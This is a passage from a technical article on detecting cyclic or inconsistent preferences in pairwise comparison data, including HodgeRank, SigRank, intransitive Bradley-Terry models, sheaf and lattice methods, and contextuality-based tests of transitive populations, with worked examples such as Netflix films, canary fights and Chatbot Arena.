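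Jiang and colleagues look for doubtful placements using the relative curl, which is a triangle's curl divided by three times the fitted score gap between two of its items. An absolute value above 1 means the cyclic flow on that pair is larger than the gap. Only two relative curls exceeded 1, both for the pair *Witness* and *October Sky*: 3.60 in the triangle with *The Waterboy* and 4.13 in the triangle with *Interview with the Vampire*.

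These figures look alarming mainly because the two films nearly tie. Their fitted scores under the difference in shares are 0.107 and 0.111, so the curls themselves are only about 0.04 and 0.05. The table shows that the order of the two films is unreliable, but the gap of 0.004 alone was enough reason to distrust it.

The same researchers also tested seven currencies, using exchange rates from November 2007. Exchange rates multiply along a chain of trades, so their logarithms add and can serve as margins. One US dollar bought 0.6869 euros, and one euro bought 166.94 yen. Changing one dollar to yen through euros therefore gave 114.67 yen, the same as changing it directly. All the triangles had a curl of zero to within rounding. Every pair of currencies had a rate, so there was no harmonic part either, and a single value for each currency explained all the rates. Nobody could therefore profit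 by trading around a loop. The rates came from an online converter, which may have guaranteed this result by calculating some rates from others.

### Why complete data give the Borda count

When sources have compared every pair equally often, the least-squares fit has a simple solution. If the scores sum to zero, then

```
s_i  =  (1/n) × (sum of item i's margins over the other items)
```

where n is the number of items. The Borda count, a voting rule from 1781, gives an item one point for every item that a voter ranks below it and adds up the points. With margins of 1 and −1, an item's margins from one voter sum to its wins minus its losses, which is twice its wins minus (n − 1). The two methods therefore put the items in the same order, and HodgeRank extends the Borda count to incomplete and unevenly collected data.

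HodgeRank also inherits the Borda count's weaknesses. Suppose three voters rank A over B over C, and two rank B over C over A. A majority prefers A to both B and C, and everyone prefers B to C. Both methods still put B first, with Borda points of 7 for B, 6 for A and 2 for C, and HodgeRank scores of 0.27, 0.13 and −0.40. The Kemeny rule, which picks the ranking that contradicts the fewest pairwise votes, would put A first but is hard to compute when there are many items. The cyclicity ratio here is 0.31, even though the majority preferences contain no cycle.

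### Could the ranking be chance?

Least squares returns scores even if every judgment was a coin toss. Luo and Liu (2026), in *Likelihood-Free Significant Rankability Test through Hodge Projection*, propose SigRank, which tests whether the scores reflect more than chance. Its statistic is the share of the flow that item scores explain, or one minus the cyclicity ratio. The test keeps the comparison graph, the weights and the sizes of the margins, but flips the margins' signs at random. The p-value is the proportion of sign patterns whose explained share is at least as large as the observed one.

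In the example with margins of 2, 2 and 1, scores explain two thirds of the flow. Six of the eight possible sign patterns give at least that large a share, so the p-value is 0.75. Three comparisons are too few to show that a ranking exists, even if they fit one perfectly. Luo and Liu show how evidence accumulates when triangles share an item. One win-or-lose triangle without a cycle also has a p-value of 0.75, but eleven of them analysed together have a p-value of 0.75¹¹, or 0.042.

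They also give a larger example with five items and sixteen comparisons, all of which fit a single order. Scores explain 86% of the flow, and only 28 of the 65,536 possible sign patterns give a share at least that high. With the same pairs but mostly cyclic preferences, scores explain 6% of the flow, and the p-value is 0.90.

SigRank is most useful when repeated judgments are not independent, for example because the same annotators judged a pair several times. Luo and Liu simulated 18 equally good items, with nine comparisons for each of 54 pairs. When the judgments of a pair had a correlation of 0.1, a standard Bradley–Terry test wrongly detected differences in 59% of datasets, instead of the intended 5%. SigRank's error rate stayed at about 5%, but it has lower power. With independent judgments and one moderate level of real differences, it detected the differences in 52% of datasets, compared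 with 70% for the Bradley–Terry test.

They also applied both tests to Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two chatbots' answers, treating each pair of models in each language as one margin. Among eight models in the LLaMA family, scores explained 80% of the flow, against an average of 26% under random signs, and both tests found a ranking. The Pythia group had only two models, one of which won 109 of 164 comparisons. The Bradley–Terry test found a difference between them, but SigRank did not. Scores explained 76% of the flow, against an average of 68% under random signs. That average was high because a few languages supplied most of the comparisons. Only seven languages had a nonzero margin, so SigRank had few margins to use. Luo and Liu stress that failing to detect a ranking does not show that there is none.

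### A model that allows cycles

A significant SigRank result rules out coin tosses but not cycles, because a flow can contain both a strong ranking and strong cycles. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa, 2026) estimates the two together. In the ordinary Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds that i beats j are s_i − s_j. The new model adds a curl term and can include known facts about the pair. A prior distribution pulls the curl term towards zero unless the data support it.

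The model gives a probability that the underlying preferences are transitive, which the cyclicity ratio cannot do. It checks weak stochastic transitivity, which requires that if i beats j at least half the time and j beats k at least half the time, then i beats k at least half the time.

Okahara and colleagues simulated ten items with 20 comparisons per pair. The version of their model that uses no facts about the pairs produced 95% intervals that contained the true log-odds 93% of the time, compared with 36% for a Bayesian Bradley–Terry model without the curl term. They generated the data from their own model, with substantial cycles, so the result shows how inaccurate the intervals can be when a model ignores cycles that exist, but not how common cycles are.

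Real cycles appeared in a dataset of 10,693 fights among ten canaries, recorded in the 1930s. The curl part made up 43% of the squared size of the estimated log-odds, and every sample from the fitted model was intransitive. Males usually beat females, but females tended to beat their own mates in the breeding season. In one cycle that fits this pattern, a female beat her mate, he beat another male, and that male beat her. The birds' sex and pairings explained 82% of the gradient part but only 34% of the curl part, so most of the cyclic behaviour had some other cause. A second dataset, of 503 encounters among nine guanacos, was inconclusive, with a 63% probability of weak transitivity.

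The model defines a preference for every pair, including pairs nobody compared. Okahara and colleagues warn that the estimates for those pairs are extrapolations that the data alone cannot determine. On the four-item ring, for example, the estimate for A against C determines whether the cycle appears among A, B and C or among A, C and D.

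## Can rankings be checked without turning them into numbers?

HodgeRank's results depend on how the analyst turns preferences into margins. For the six Netflix films, three kinds of margin gave three different rankings. A method that Sargsyan published in December 2025 and revised in July 2026 avoids this choice by comparing the rankings directly. It uses only the order in which each source ranks the items, so the strength of a preference doesn't affect the result.

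The method is meant for sources that have each ranked only some of the items, such as reviewers who each read some of the submissions. The analyst wants one ranking that agrees with every source, and so must find and fix any disagreement about shared items, which a vote would not remove.

### Comparing rankings where they overlap

The discrete order sheaf generalizes the sheaf of rankings from the earlier three-source example. A source's stalk contains every total order on the items that source has seen, so a source that has seen four items has a stalk with 24 members. An edge's stalk contains every total order on the items both of its sources have seen. The obstruction locus is the set of edges whose two sources order their shared items differently. Sargsyan calls the number of these edges the incompatibility index.

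In one example, source 1 ranks A over B over C, source 2 ranks B over C over D, and source 3 ranks C over D over A.

| Sources | Shared items | First source's order | Second source's order | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | B, C | B over C | B over C | no |
| 2 and 3 | C, D | C over D | C over D | no |
| 1 and 3 | A, C | A over C | C over A | yes |

The index is 1, and the obstruction locus is the edge between sources 1 and 3. The analyst doesn't need to choose a threshold, because two orders are either the same or different. In the original three-source example, the two sources on each edge share only one item, so the index is 0 despite the cycle.

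### Merging sources

Sargsyan detects that cycle with a second operation, the pushforward, which merges several sources into one. The merged source covers every item that any of the original sources covered. Its stalk contains only the orders that agree with every original source's ranking, so the stalk is empty when no such order exists.

Drawing an arrow from X to Y whenever one of the merged sources ranks X above Y shows whether the merged stalk is empty. It is empty exactly when the arrows contain a directed cycle. An order belongs to the merged stalk exactly when it respects every arrow, and no order can respect every arrow in a cycle, because it would have to put an item above itself. If there is no cycle, some item has no arrow pointing to it. Otherwise one could walk backwards along the arrows forever, and since there are finitely many items, the walk would eventually return to an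 earlier item and complete a cycle. Putting that item first, removing it, and repeating with the remaining items produces an order that respects every arrow.

In the three-source example, the arrows run from A to B, B to C and C to A, so the merged stalk is empty. An index of 0 therefore does not guarantee a common ranking.

An analyst can also merge the sources in stages. After the first merge, a conflict appears on an edge, but its location depends on which two sources the analyst merged.

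| Merged first | Only order that fits both | Remaining source | New conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | A over B over C | 3: C over A | A and C |
| 2 and 3 | B over C over A | 1: A over B | A and B |
| 1 and 3 | C over A over B | 2: B over C | B and C |

The intermediate conflicts are not evidence against any particular source, although in each case the remaining source appears to be the one that disagrees with the others. Sargsyan proves that the final merged stalk doesn't depend on the order of the merges, and here it is always empty.

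The index can also fall when nothing has improved. With Condorcet's three voters, all three edges are in conflict. Merging the first two voters leaves an empty stalk, which has no order to compare with the third voter's. By Sargsyan's convention, an edge with an empty stalk at one end doesn't count, so the index falls from 3 to 0. So after a merge, an analyst has to check for empty stalks as well as conflicting edges.

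### What the simulations show

Sargsyan tested the method only on simulated data. In the first experiment, sources ranked three items at random, with 200,000 trials on each of seven small graphs. Two random rankings of three items agree one time in six, so 5/6 of edges should be in conflict, and the simulated averages matched this. On a connected graph, the chance that all sources agree depends only on the number of sources, and is about 2.8% for three and 0.46% for four. These figures follow from simple probability, so the experiment is mainly a check on the code.

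The second experiment drew rankings from the Mallows model, in which a ranking is less likely the more pairs of items it orders differently from a reference ranking. At the start, the three sources had reference rankings that formed a Condorcet cycle, and the rankings drawn for each source varied widely around its reference. By the end, all three sources had the same reference ranking, and the drawn rankings stayed close to it. The mean index fell from 2.52 to 0.88 conflicting edges out of three, and the share of trials in which all three sources agreed rose from about 2% to about 58%.

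The index therefore falls, as it should, when sources come to agree. But completely random rankings would give a mean of 2.50, almost the same as the starting value, so the index can't distinguish sources scattered around a Condorcet cycle from sources with no common structure.

In a larger simulation with 50 voters and eight items, 174 of the 179 edges were in conflict, so a list of conflicts gives an analyst little idea of where to look. When Sargsyan merged five of these voters, the stalk was empty. Merging groups of three to 50 uniformly random voters also failed every time. Both checks are therefore more informative when sources mostly agree.

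The checks are fast. Comparing the rankings on all 179 edges took 0.15 milliseconds. Testing a merge of five sources with 12 items took about one millisecond, whereas trying all 479 million orders would have taken an estimated 2.7 minutes.

### Does the method need a sheaf?

When every source has seen every item, the index counts only the pairs of sources whose rankings differ. Two sources that differ only in the order of the last two of eight items add as much to it as two sources with opposite rankings. The merge test is ordinary cycle detection, which an analyst could run on all the judgments without using sheaves.

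Sargsyan accepts that comparing edges on a fixed graph doesn't require a sheaf, but argues that, among other benefits, a sheaf can track a conflict through successive merges as it moves from an edge into an empty stalk. Sargsyan is right that an edge-by-edge comparison can't represent a conflict inside a merged source, but a list of arrows would also track the conflict through merges. The arrows for a merged group are those of all its members, which is also why the order of merging doesn't matter.

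The other argument is that the construction extends without redesign to partial orders, which can leave some pairs unranked. The definition does extend, but the absence of a cycle no longer guarantees consistency. Suppose source 1 deliberately leaves A and C unranked, source 2 ranks A over B, and source 3 ranks B over C. There is no cycle, but any order that fits sources 2 and 3 ranks A over C. That conflicts with source 1's judgment, so the merged stalk is empty. An analyst would first have to decide whether a source left a pair unranked deliberately or never compared it.

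*Rank-based linkage I* (2023) had already used sheaves to pool incomplete comparisons. In one of its examples, two groups of five objects share three objects, and the comparisons agree on the shared part. The two sets of comparisons combine, even though twelve comparisons across the groups remain undefined and no complete ranking system exists. Agreement on the overlaps can therefore be enough when the analyst doesn't need a complete ranking.

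The method makes little use of the more advanced parts of sheaf theory. The index only counts the conflicting edges in one set of rankings and is not a cohomological invariant. The discrete order sheaf always has global sections, since any ranking of all the items produces one. Sargsyan lists H⁰ as empty for Condorcet's voters, which can only mean that their actual rankings are not a global section. Adding filled triangles to the source graph would impose no new condition. Any items that three sources share are also shared by each pair of them, so agreement on the edges guarantees agreement on the triangle.

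The claims in the abstract became more modest between versions. Sargsyan first wrote that the method identifies which interactions between voters "cause aggregation failure", and that global methods cannot provide this information. The revised abstract claims only that the method identifies which pairs of voters fail to cohere. This is more accurate, since the three-source example fails without any conflicting pair. In the revised paper, Sargsyan also acknowledges that HodgeRank can locate inconsistency in pairs of items.

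### Preferences that can be combined

The discrete order sheaf can show that rankings conflict, but it has no operation for combining them when they do. *Network Preference Dynamics using Lattice Theory* (Riess, Henselman-Petrusek and colleagues, 2023) uses a more flexible kind of preference that can always be combined. It represents each source's preferences as a preorder, a transitive set of comparisons of the form "X is at least as good as Y". If the set contains the comparison in both directions, the source is indifferent between X and Y. If it contains neither, the source is undecided. Numerical scores cannot express this difference, because they compare every pair.

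One preorder is below another if the second contains all of its comparisons. The lowest preorder contains no comparisons between different items, and the highest treats all items as equally good. With this ordering, preorders form a lattice, which means that any two have a meet and a join. The meet is the highest preorder below both, and consists of the comparisons they share. The join is the lowest preorder above both, and consists of the comparisons in either one plus any that follow from them by transitivity.

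| Judgments | Meet | Join |
|---|---|---|
| A over B; B over A | undecided | A and B tied |
| A over B; B over C | undecided | A over B over C |
| A over B; B over C; C over A | undecided | all three tied |

The last row is the three-source example. Its merged stalk was empty, but the join still exists and ties all three items. If the sources report only strict preferences, a tie between different items appears in the join exactly when the judgments contain a cycle. The join therefore detects the same conflicts as the merge test, and it also shows which items are involved. For example, if the three sources also ranked a fourth item D last, the join would tie A, B and C but keep them above D. But someone who sees only the join can't tell whether a tie comes from a cycle or from sources that consider the items equally good.

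### The Tarski Laplacian

*Cellular Sheaves of Lattices and the Tarski Laplacian* (Ghrist and Riess, 2020) develops a theory of sheaves whose stalks are lattices. Lattice elements can't be subtracted, so the usual coboundary and sheaf Laplacian are not available. Ghrist and Riess instead use the Tarski Laplacian, which they named after Alfred Tarski because the theory relies on his fixed-point theorem.

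Riess (2022), in *Lattice Theory in Multi-Agent Systems*, gives a slightly simpler version. For a source v, the Laplacian takes each neighbour w's data x_w, applies the restriction map F_w to bring it to the shared edge, and then applies a return map R_v to bring it into v's stalk. The meet of the results is the output:

```
(Lx)_v  =  meet over neighbours w of  R_v(F_w(x_w))
```

R_v(y) is the largest element of v's stalk whose restriction to the edge is no higher than y. Data x form a global section exactly when x_v is at or below (Lx)_v for every source v. If this condition holds, then for an edge between v and w, x_v is at or below R_v(F_w(x_w)), so by the definition of R_v, F_v(x_v) is at or below F_w(x_w). Exchanging v and w gives the opposite inequality, so the two ends of the edge agree. Conversely, if they agree, x_v is one of the elements whose restriction is no higher than F_w(x_w),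 so it is at or below the largest such element, R_v(F_w(x_w)).

This also gives a procedure for reaching agreement. In each round, every source replaces its data with the meet of its own data and the Laplacian's output. If the lattices are finite, the process stops after finitely many rounds. *Categorical Diffusion of Weighted Lattices* (Ghrist, Lopez and colleagues, 2025) shows that the process ends at the highest global section below the starting data, so it removes no more than agreement requires.

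Suppose three sources in a line have each ranked A, B and C. Each source then keeps the comparisons it shares with its neighbours.

| Source | Start | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A over B over C | A over B, A over C | A over C |
| 2 | A over C over B | A over C | A over C |
| 3 | B over A over C | A over C | A over C |

The sources end with the one comparison on which they all agreed, A above C. With many sources, however, a single dissenter is enough to remove a comparison that everyone else accepts. Suppose the sources used joins instead. Source 2 puts C over B and source 3 puts B over A, so transitivity would add "C is at least as good as A". Combined with the shared ranking of A above C, this would leave the sources indifferent between all three items.

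When sources have seen different items, the restriction maps have to drop some of them. Ghrist and Riess require restriction maps to preserve joins, but dropping items doesn't. Joining "A over B" with "B over C" and then dropping B leaves "A over C", but dropping B first leaves nothing to join. Dropping items does preserve meets, so the theory still works if the analyst reverses the lattice's order, which swaps meets and joins. Each source then adds its neighbours' comparisons of the items they share.

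Even so, the procedure leaves the original three-source example unchanged, because its cyclic judgments already form a global section. The Tarski Laplacian therefore misses this kind of cycle, as the edge-by-edge check does.

Converting numerical data to lattices can also hide a conflict. Ghrist and Riess consider a loop of one-dimensional vector spaces with a twist, like the triangle with a reversed scale, and replace each space with the lattice of its subspaces. A one-dimensional space has only two subspaces, zero and the whole line. Reversing the scale leaves both unchanged, so the reversal disappears from the data.

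Ghrist and colleagues generalise the Tarski Laplacian so that the two ends of an edge need to agree only within a tolerance, which the analyst sets separately for each edge and direction. Their examples include finding shortest paths, synchronising clocks and scheduling, so it is unclear how useful this would be for preferences.

### Preferences that change over a network

Riess and colleagues use the lattice of preorders to model agents who revise their preferences after hearing from their neighbours. In each round, an agent collects its neighbours' preferences, keeps every comparison that at least r neighbours share, and adds any comparisons that follow by transitivity. It then combines the result with its own preferences, for example by taking the join if it is willing to learn new comparisons, or the meet if it keeps only those of its own that its neighbours confirm.

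The threshold r can determine what happens to a cycle. Suppose an agent's three neighbours hold Condorcet's rankings. With r = 2, each majority preference passes, and transitivity turns the cycle into a three-way tie. With r = 3, no comparison passes, and the combined preference is undecided. In general, setting r to 1 gives the join of the neighbours' preferences, and setting it to the number of neighbours gives the meet. The paper's text reverses these two cases, although its formal definition of coalitions implies the correct version.

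If every step is monotone, meaning that adding comparisons to the input never removes any from the output, then stable sets of preferences exist and form a lattice. With finitely many items, the process always reaches a stable set if agents only add comparisons or only remove them. Riess and colleagues leave mixtures of adding and removing for future work.

They also simulated 20 agents with preferences over five items. The agents reported their preferences honestly, had random thresholds and updated by taking joins. Every run reached a stable set of preferences, but total disagreement between neighbours never fell. In the example they examined closely, agents who disagreed at the start disagreed more at the end. They concluded that the process appears to amplify disagreements.

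The measure of disagreement makes this conclusion doubtful. It counts cases where one agent holds "X is at least as good as Y" and its neighbour holds "Y is at least as good as X". Taking joins only adds comparisons, so this count could not have fallen in any run. The measure also treats shared indifference as disagreement, so two agents who both consider all five items equally good would receive the highest possible score.

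## Can a majority cycle come from people who are each consistent?

Yes, Condorcet's three voters each have a transitive ranking, but their majority preferences form a cycle. Liu and colleagues model labelers who each rank n responses from the top down, choosing the next response with a probability proportional to its appeal. With three or more labelers, the chance of a majority cycle somewhere among the responses approaches 1 exponentially fast as n grows. A cycle among three particular responses is much rarer, with a chance of 1 in 18 if three labelers rank them purely at random.

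A majority cycle is therefore weak evidence that anyone's own judgments are inconsistent. An analyst who has everyone's full rankings can check this directly. But often one panel compares A with B, another compares B with C and a third compares C with A, and the analyst knows only the proportion of each panel that preferred each item. The analyst must then work out whether a single population of people with transitive rankings could have produced all three proportions.

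### One distribution behind separate panels

Physicists face a similar problem in quantum experiments, where some measurements cannot be made together. Abramsky and Brandenburger (2011), in *The Sheaf-Theoretic Structure Of Non-Locality and Contextuality*, describe it using sheaves. They call a set of measurements that can be made together a context, and each context has a probability distribution over its joint outcomes. The distributions are compatible if any two contexts give the same probabilities for the measurements they share. A global section is a single distribution over the outcomes of all the measurements that reproduces every context's distribution. If the distributions are compatible but have no global section, the data are contextual. Bozzetto and Hance (2026), in *Warring Contextualities*, warn that physicists also use "contextual" in a second sense, introduced by Spekkens.

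In one of Abramsky and Brandenburger's examples, Alice can measure a or a′, Bob can measure b or b′, and every outcome is 0 or 1.

| Measurements | Chance that the outcomes differ |
|---|---|
| a and b | 0 |
| a′ and b | 1/4 |
| a and b′ | 1/4 |
| a′ and b′ | 3/4 |

Each measurement gives 0 half the time, whatever the other person measures, so the distributions are compatible. Suppose all four measurements had outcomes at once. Whenever a′ and b′ differed, two neighbors in the chain a′, b, a, b′ would also have to differ. The chance of that is at most 1/4 + 0 + 1/4 = 1/2, but a′ and b′ differ 3/4 of the time, so there is no global section.

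For preferences, each comparison is a measurement and each panel is a context. If each panel judges a different pair, the panels share no comparisons and are trivially compatible. A global section in Abramsky and Brandenburger's sense also always exists, because the analyst can treat the three answers as independent. To test whether the data could come from people with transitive preferences, the analyst must allow only the six combinations of answers that correspond to total orders, excluding the two cycles. With one pair per panel, only this restriction can reveal an inconsistency, and sheaf theory mainly provides vocabulary. Compatibility matters when panels judge some of the same pairs. If 60% of one panel and 80% of another prefer A to B, then no single population fits both, apart from sampling error.

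The test is a linear programme. Its unknowns are the shares of the population that hold each ranking. These shares must be non-negative, add up to 1 and reproduce the observed proportions. Standard software can determine whether such shares exist.

Economists and psychologists know this as a test of the random-utility model, in which people's utilities for the items vary at random and each person picks the item with the higher utility. Block and Marschak showed in 1960 that, for pairwise choices, this model is equivalent to a distribution over rankings, according to *Primary Facets Of Order Polytopes* (2015). *Extended Formulations for Order Polytopes through Network Flows* (Davis-Stober, Doignon and colleagues, 2017) describes the test geometrically. Each ranking is a point with a coordinate of 1 or 0 for each ordered pair of items, and all mixtures of these points form the linear order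 polytope. The proportions can come from transitive people exactly when they lie in this polytope.

### Three items

With three items, the test needs only addition. Each column below is a ranking, with ABC meaning A over B over C.

| | ABC | BCA | CAB | CBA | BAC | ACB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B over C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C over A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
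| Total | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Every ranking satisfies one or two of the three preferences, so in any population of transitive people, the three proportions add up to between 1 and 2. Conversely, for any three proportions whose sum is in this range, there is a transitive population that produces them.

Suppose 60% of the first panel chose A over B, 60% of the second chose B over C, and 60% of the third chose C over A. The majorities form a cycle, but the three proportions sum to only 1.8. Fifteen people could produce these proportions if four held each of the first three rankings in the table and one held each of the other three. Nine of the fifteen would then prefer A to B, nine B to C, and nine C to A.

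If the proportions were 80% each, the sum would be 2.4, and no transitive population could produce them. In *The Contextual Fraction as a Measure of Contextuality*, Abramsky, Barbosa and Mansfield (2017) measure how far such data are from having a global section by finding the largest share that a global section could explain. They call the remainder the contextual fraction. Here, a fifth of the population could hold each of Condorcet's three rankings, which explains 60% of the data. No larger share is possible, because every transitive ranking puts B above A, C above B or A above C, and only 20% of the relevant panel gave each of those answers. The contextual fraction is therefore 0.4. The other 40% of the population would have to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

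Abramsky and colleagues prove that the contextual fraction equals the largest violation of any inequality that noncontextual data must satisfy, measured as a share of the largest violation possible. In this case the sum exceeds its limit of 2 by 0.4, out of a possible 1.

HodgeRank's cyclicity ratio doesn't distinguish the two cases, because the best-fitting scores are equal in each, which makes the ratio 1. If each margin is the difference in shares, the curl is 0.6 in the first case and 1.8 in the second. Transitive people can produce any curl between −1 and 1.

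Proportions can also fail the test when the majorities form no cycle. Suppose 95% prefer A to B, 95% prefer B to C, and 60% prefer A to C. The majority ranking is A over B over C. But if the panels represent one population with transitive preferences, at least 90% of it must prefer both A to B and B to C, and therefore A to C, so 60% is too low.

### Could errors or chance explain a failure?

Suppose people have transitive rankings but give the wrong answer with probability e, independently and at the same rate on every pair. Each proportion p and the sum S then change as follows:

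```
p  becomes  (1 − e)p + e(1 − p)  =  e + (1 − 2e)p
S  becomes  3e + (1 − 2e)S
```

If e is at most one half, the new sum is largest when S is 2, where it equals 2 − e. Errors of this kind therefore can't raise the expected sum above 2.

Errors concentrated on one pair can push the sum of the shares preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A above 2. If everyone ranks A over B over C, the expected sum is 2, plus the error rate on A against C, minus the error rates on the other two pairs. If people judge A against C wrongly 20% of the time and never misjudge the other pairs, the expected sum is 2.2. A badly worded question could cause this, but closeness in quality alone would be unlikely to, since A and C are the furthest apart.

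Errors can also hide a real violation, because they pull every proportion towards one half. Suppose the proportions would be 80% without errors. If each person makes errors 25% of the time, the proportions fall to 65% and pass the test. Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms*, saw a similar effect when they tested 20 language models on choices between gambles. They treated each model as a mixture of rankings, using the probabilities it gave to the two options. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, increased the average number of passes from 25.2 to 28.1 out of 30. They think the higher temperature moved the probabilities closer to one half, where they always pass.

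With 100 independent judgments per pair, an observed sum of 2.4 has a standard error of about 0.07, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. A one-sided test at the 5% level would reject a transitive population if the sum exceeded about 2.13, which is an average of roughly 71% per pair. The 60% proportions are weaker evidence, even of a majority cycle, because each is only about two standard errors above one half.

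In the original three-source example, each panel has one source and the sum is 3, the highest possible. But sources drawn at random from a population split equally between Condorcet's rankings would give the same three answers 30% of the time.

### What the test assumes

The test assumes that the panels come from one population. If the first panel contained only people who rank A over B over C, the second only people who rank B over C over A, and the third only people who rank C over A over B, all three proportions would be 100%. Everyone's preferences would be transitive, yet the contextual fraction would be 1. Assigning people to panels at random makes this unlikely.

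It also assumes that people judge a pair the same way whatever else they see. Song and colleagues found that language models may not. When they showed each of 12 models its ten most recent choices before each new one, the average number of passes fell from 26.4 to 16.7 out of 30. The results also depended heavily on question order. Across ten orders, one model's passes ranged from none to all 30.

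Physicists make a corresponding assumption, called no-signalling or non-disturbance, that the outcomes of a measurement have the same probabilities in every context. An analyst can't check this assumption if three panels each judge a different pair, but could have a second panel judge A against B alongside different items and see whether the proportion preferring A changes.

The same test also works for one person who answers each question many times. The "population" is then the set of rankings the person holds at different moments. *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences* uses the test this way, with 15 choices for each pair of five items. If a person passes, their answers could come from a ranking that changes over time but is always transitive.

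### More items

With up to five items and data on every pair, checking every set of three is enough to tell whether a transitive population could have produced the data. With six items, every set of three can pass even though no such population exists. Suppose everyone puts D above B and C, E above A and C, and F above A and B, and opinion is evenly split on every other pair. All 20 sets of three pass. But nobody can prefer both A to D and B to E, because their ranking would run from A to D to B to E and back to A. The same is true of any two of the preferences A over D, B over E and C over F. Each person can therefore hold at most one of the three, so the proportions of people holding them can add up to at most 100%, but here they add up to 150%. The contextual fraction is 0.25.

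If the only compared pairs form a ring, each person's ranking can satisfy at most all but one of the preferences around it. A majority cycle is therefore impossible to produce from consistent people only when the majorities average above a threshold, which rises with the length of the ring from about 67% for three items to 75% for four and about 91% for eleven.

The number of inequalities grows very quickly with the number of items. Davis-Stober and colleagues report that eight items need at least 488,602,996 inequalities, and that nobody had a complete list for more than seven items. According to *Adjacencies on random ordering polytopes and flow polytopes* (2022), Fishburn and Falmagne showed in 1989 that no finite set of simple conditions is enough for every number of items.

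The linear programme avoids the list of inequalities but has one unknown for each ranking. That is manageable for the 40,320 rankings of eight items, but not for the 479 million rankings of twelve. Davis-Stober and colleagues reduce the problem by representing rankings as paths through a network. Each step adds the next item to the set already ranked, and many rankings share the same steps. The unknowns are then the shares of the population that take each step, and there are 24,576 of them for twelve items. This number still roughly doubles with every extra item.

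### Why a cohomological test can miss the conflict

*The Cohomology of Non-Locality and Contextuality* (Abramsky, Mansfield and Barbosa, 2011) proposes a different test, which considers which outcomes are possible and ignores their probabilities. It starts from one possible outcome in one context and looks for matching outcomes in all the others. To turn this search into linear algebra, it also accepts sums and differences of outcomes. The test produces an element of a cohomology group related to H¹. This element, called the obstruction, is zero exactly when matching sums and differences exist. A nonzero obstruction proves that the data are contextual, but contextual data can also have a zero obstruction.

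Abramsky and colleagues illustrate a miss with a model due to Hardy. Alice and Bob have the same measurements as before, and any outcomes are possible except these:

| Measurements | Impossible outcomes |
|---|---|
| a and b′ | both 0 |
| a′ and b | both 0 |
| a′ and b′ | both 1 |

Suppose a and b are both 0, which is possible. Then b′ must be 1 because a is 0, and a′ must be 1 because b is 0. But a′ and b′ can't both be 1, so the outcome where a and b are both 0 doesn't fit any global assignment.

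The obstruction is nevertheless zero. For a and b′, the test can add the outcomes (0, 1) and (1, 0) and subtract (1, 1). The 1s cancel for a and b′ taken separately, leaving 0 for each. The combination therefore behaves like the forbidden outcome (0, 0), which lets b′ be 0 and removes the contradiction.

The test does work on some data, such as a PR box, in which three of the four pairs of measurements always agree and the fourth always disagrees. Like the triangle with a reversed scale, this is a loop with one reversal. Abramsky and colleagues conjectured that, with a suitably symmetric and connected set of contexts, the test would detect every case in which no global assignment is possible. Carù disproved this in *On the Cohomology of Contextuality* (2017) with an example in which two people each have two four-outcome measurements. No global assignment is possible, yet the obstruction is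 zero for every starting outcome. He also proved that higher cohomology groups don't help when the data satisfy no-signalling. Carù calls these misses "false positives", though they are false negatives for someone trying to detect conflicts.

*Towards a complete cohomological invariant for non-locality and contextuality* (Carù, 2018) refines the test to work for what Carù describes as the vast majority of models. *Characterization of Contextuality with Semi-Module Čech Cohomology* (Montanhano, 2021) avoids the misses by using number systems without subtraction.

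The original test ignores probabilities, so it can't detect the conflict in the 80% proportions. Some people gave each answer on every pair, so the test treats every ranking as possible. Including the probabilities still doesn't reveal the conflict if the analyst allows negative shares. Giving each of Condorcet's three rankings a share of about 47% and each of the other three a share of about −13% reproduces the 80% proportions. Abramsky and Brandenburger prove that, in their framework, compatible data always have a global section if negative probabilities are allowed. The linear programme detects the conflict because it requires every share to be zero or more.

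## Can these methods say which judgment or which annotator is at fault?

These methods can identify a single wrong judgment if enough other comparisons link the two items it compares. In sparse data, they usually narrow the search to a cycle without showing which comparison in it is wrong. Finding a faulty annotator takes more data, because each annotator must have judged enough pairs to show a distinct pattern. Even then, an annotator whose judgments differ from the others' may be the one who is right.

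### How much of an error stays where it happened

Suppose every margin fits a set of item scores except one, which is wrong by c. HodgeRank's least-squares fit shifts the scores to absorb part of the error. On the faulty pair, the residual is

```
residual  =  c (1 − R)
```

R is the effective resistance between the two items, which is the resistance you would measure between them if every comparison were a 1-ohm resistor. *Adaptive pairwise preference elicitation for decision support* (2026) notes that R is at most 1 for any pair that somebody compared, and that adding comparisons never increases it.

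The formula follows from the matrix I − δδ†, which turns margins into residuals. The correct margins are differences in scores, so they contribute nothing to the residuals. The residuals are therefore c times the faulty pair's column of the matrix. *Effective Resistances, Statistical Leverage, and Applications to Linear Equation Solving* (2010) shows that the diagonal entries of δδ† are the effective resistances, so the faulty pair's own entry in that column is 1 − R.

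A second description of R makes it easy to calculate. A spanning tree is a set of comparisons that connects all the items without forming a loop. With equal weights, R is the share of all spanning trees that contain the edge, as *Determinant-Preserving Sparsification of SDDM Matrices* (2017) explains. Every spanning tree on n items has n − 1 edges, so the values of R for all the edges add up to n − 1. This gives three cases:

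- If sources compare all n items with each other, there are n(n − 1)/2 edges, all alike. R is therefore 2/n, and the faulty pair keeps a residual of c(1 − 2/n).
- If the comparisons form a single ring, there are n edges, all alike. R is (n − 1)/n, and the residual is c/n. Every other edge has a residual of the same size, because a residual has no divergence and must run evenly around the ring.
- If the faulty edge lies on no cycle, every spanning tree contains it. R is 1 and the residual is zero, so the error leaves no trace.

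With n items and m comparisons, the share of an error that stays on its own edge averages 1 − (n − 1)/m. For 100 items, that is 10% with 110 comparisons and 90% with 1,000.

Random noise makes small residuals harder to notice. If each margin has independent noise with standard deviation σ, the noise in a pair's residual has standard deviation σ√(1 − R). For the error to produce a residual twice that size, it must be about 6.3σ on a ring of ten items, but only 2.2σ if sources compare every pair.

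### When the largest residual is on the wrong comparison

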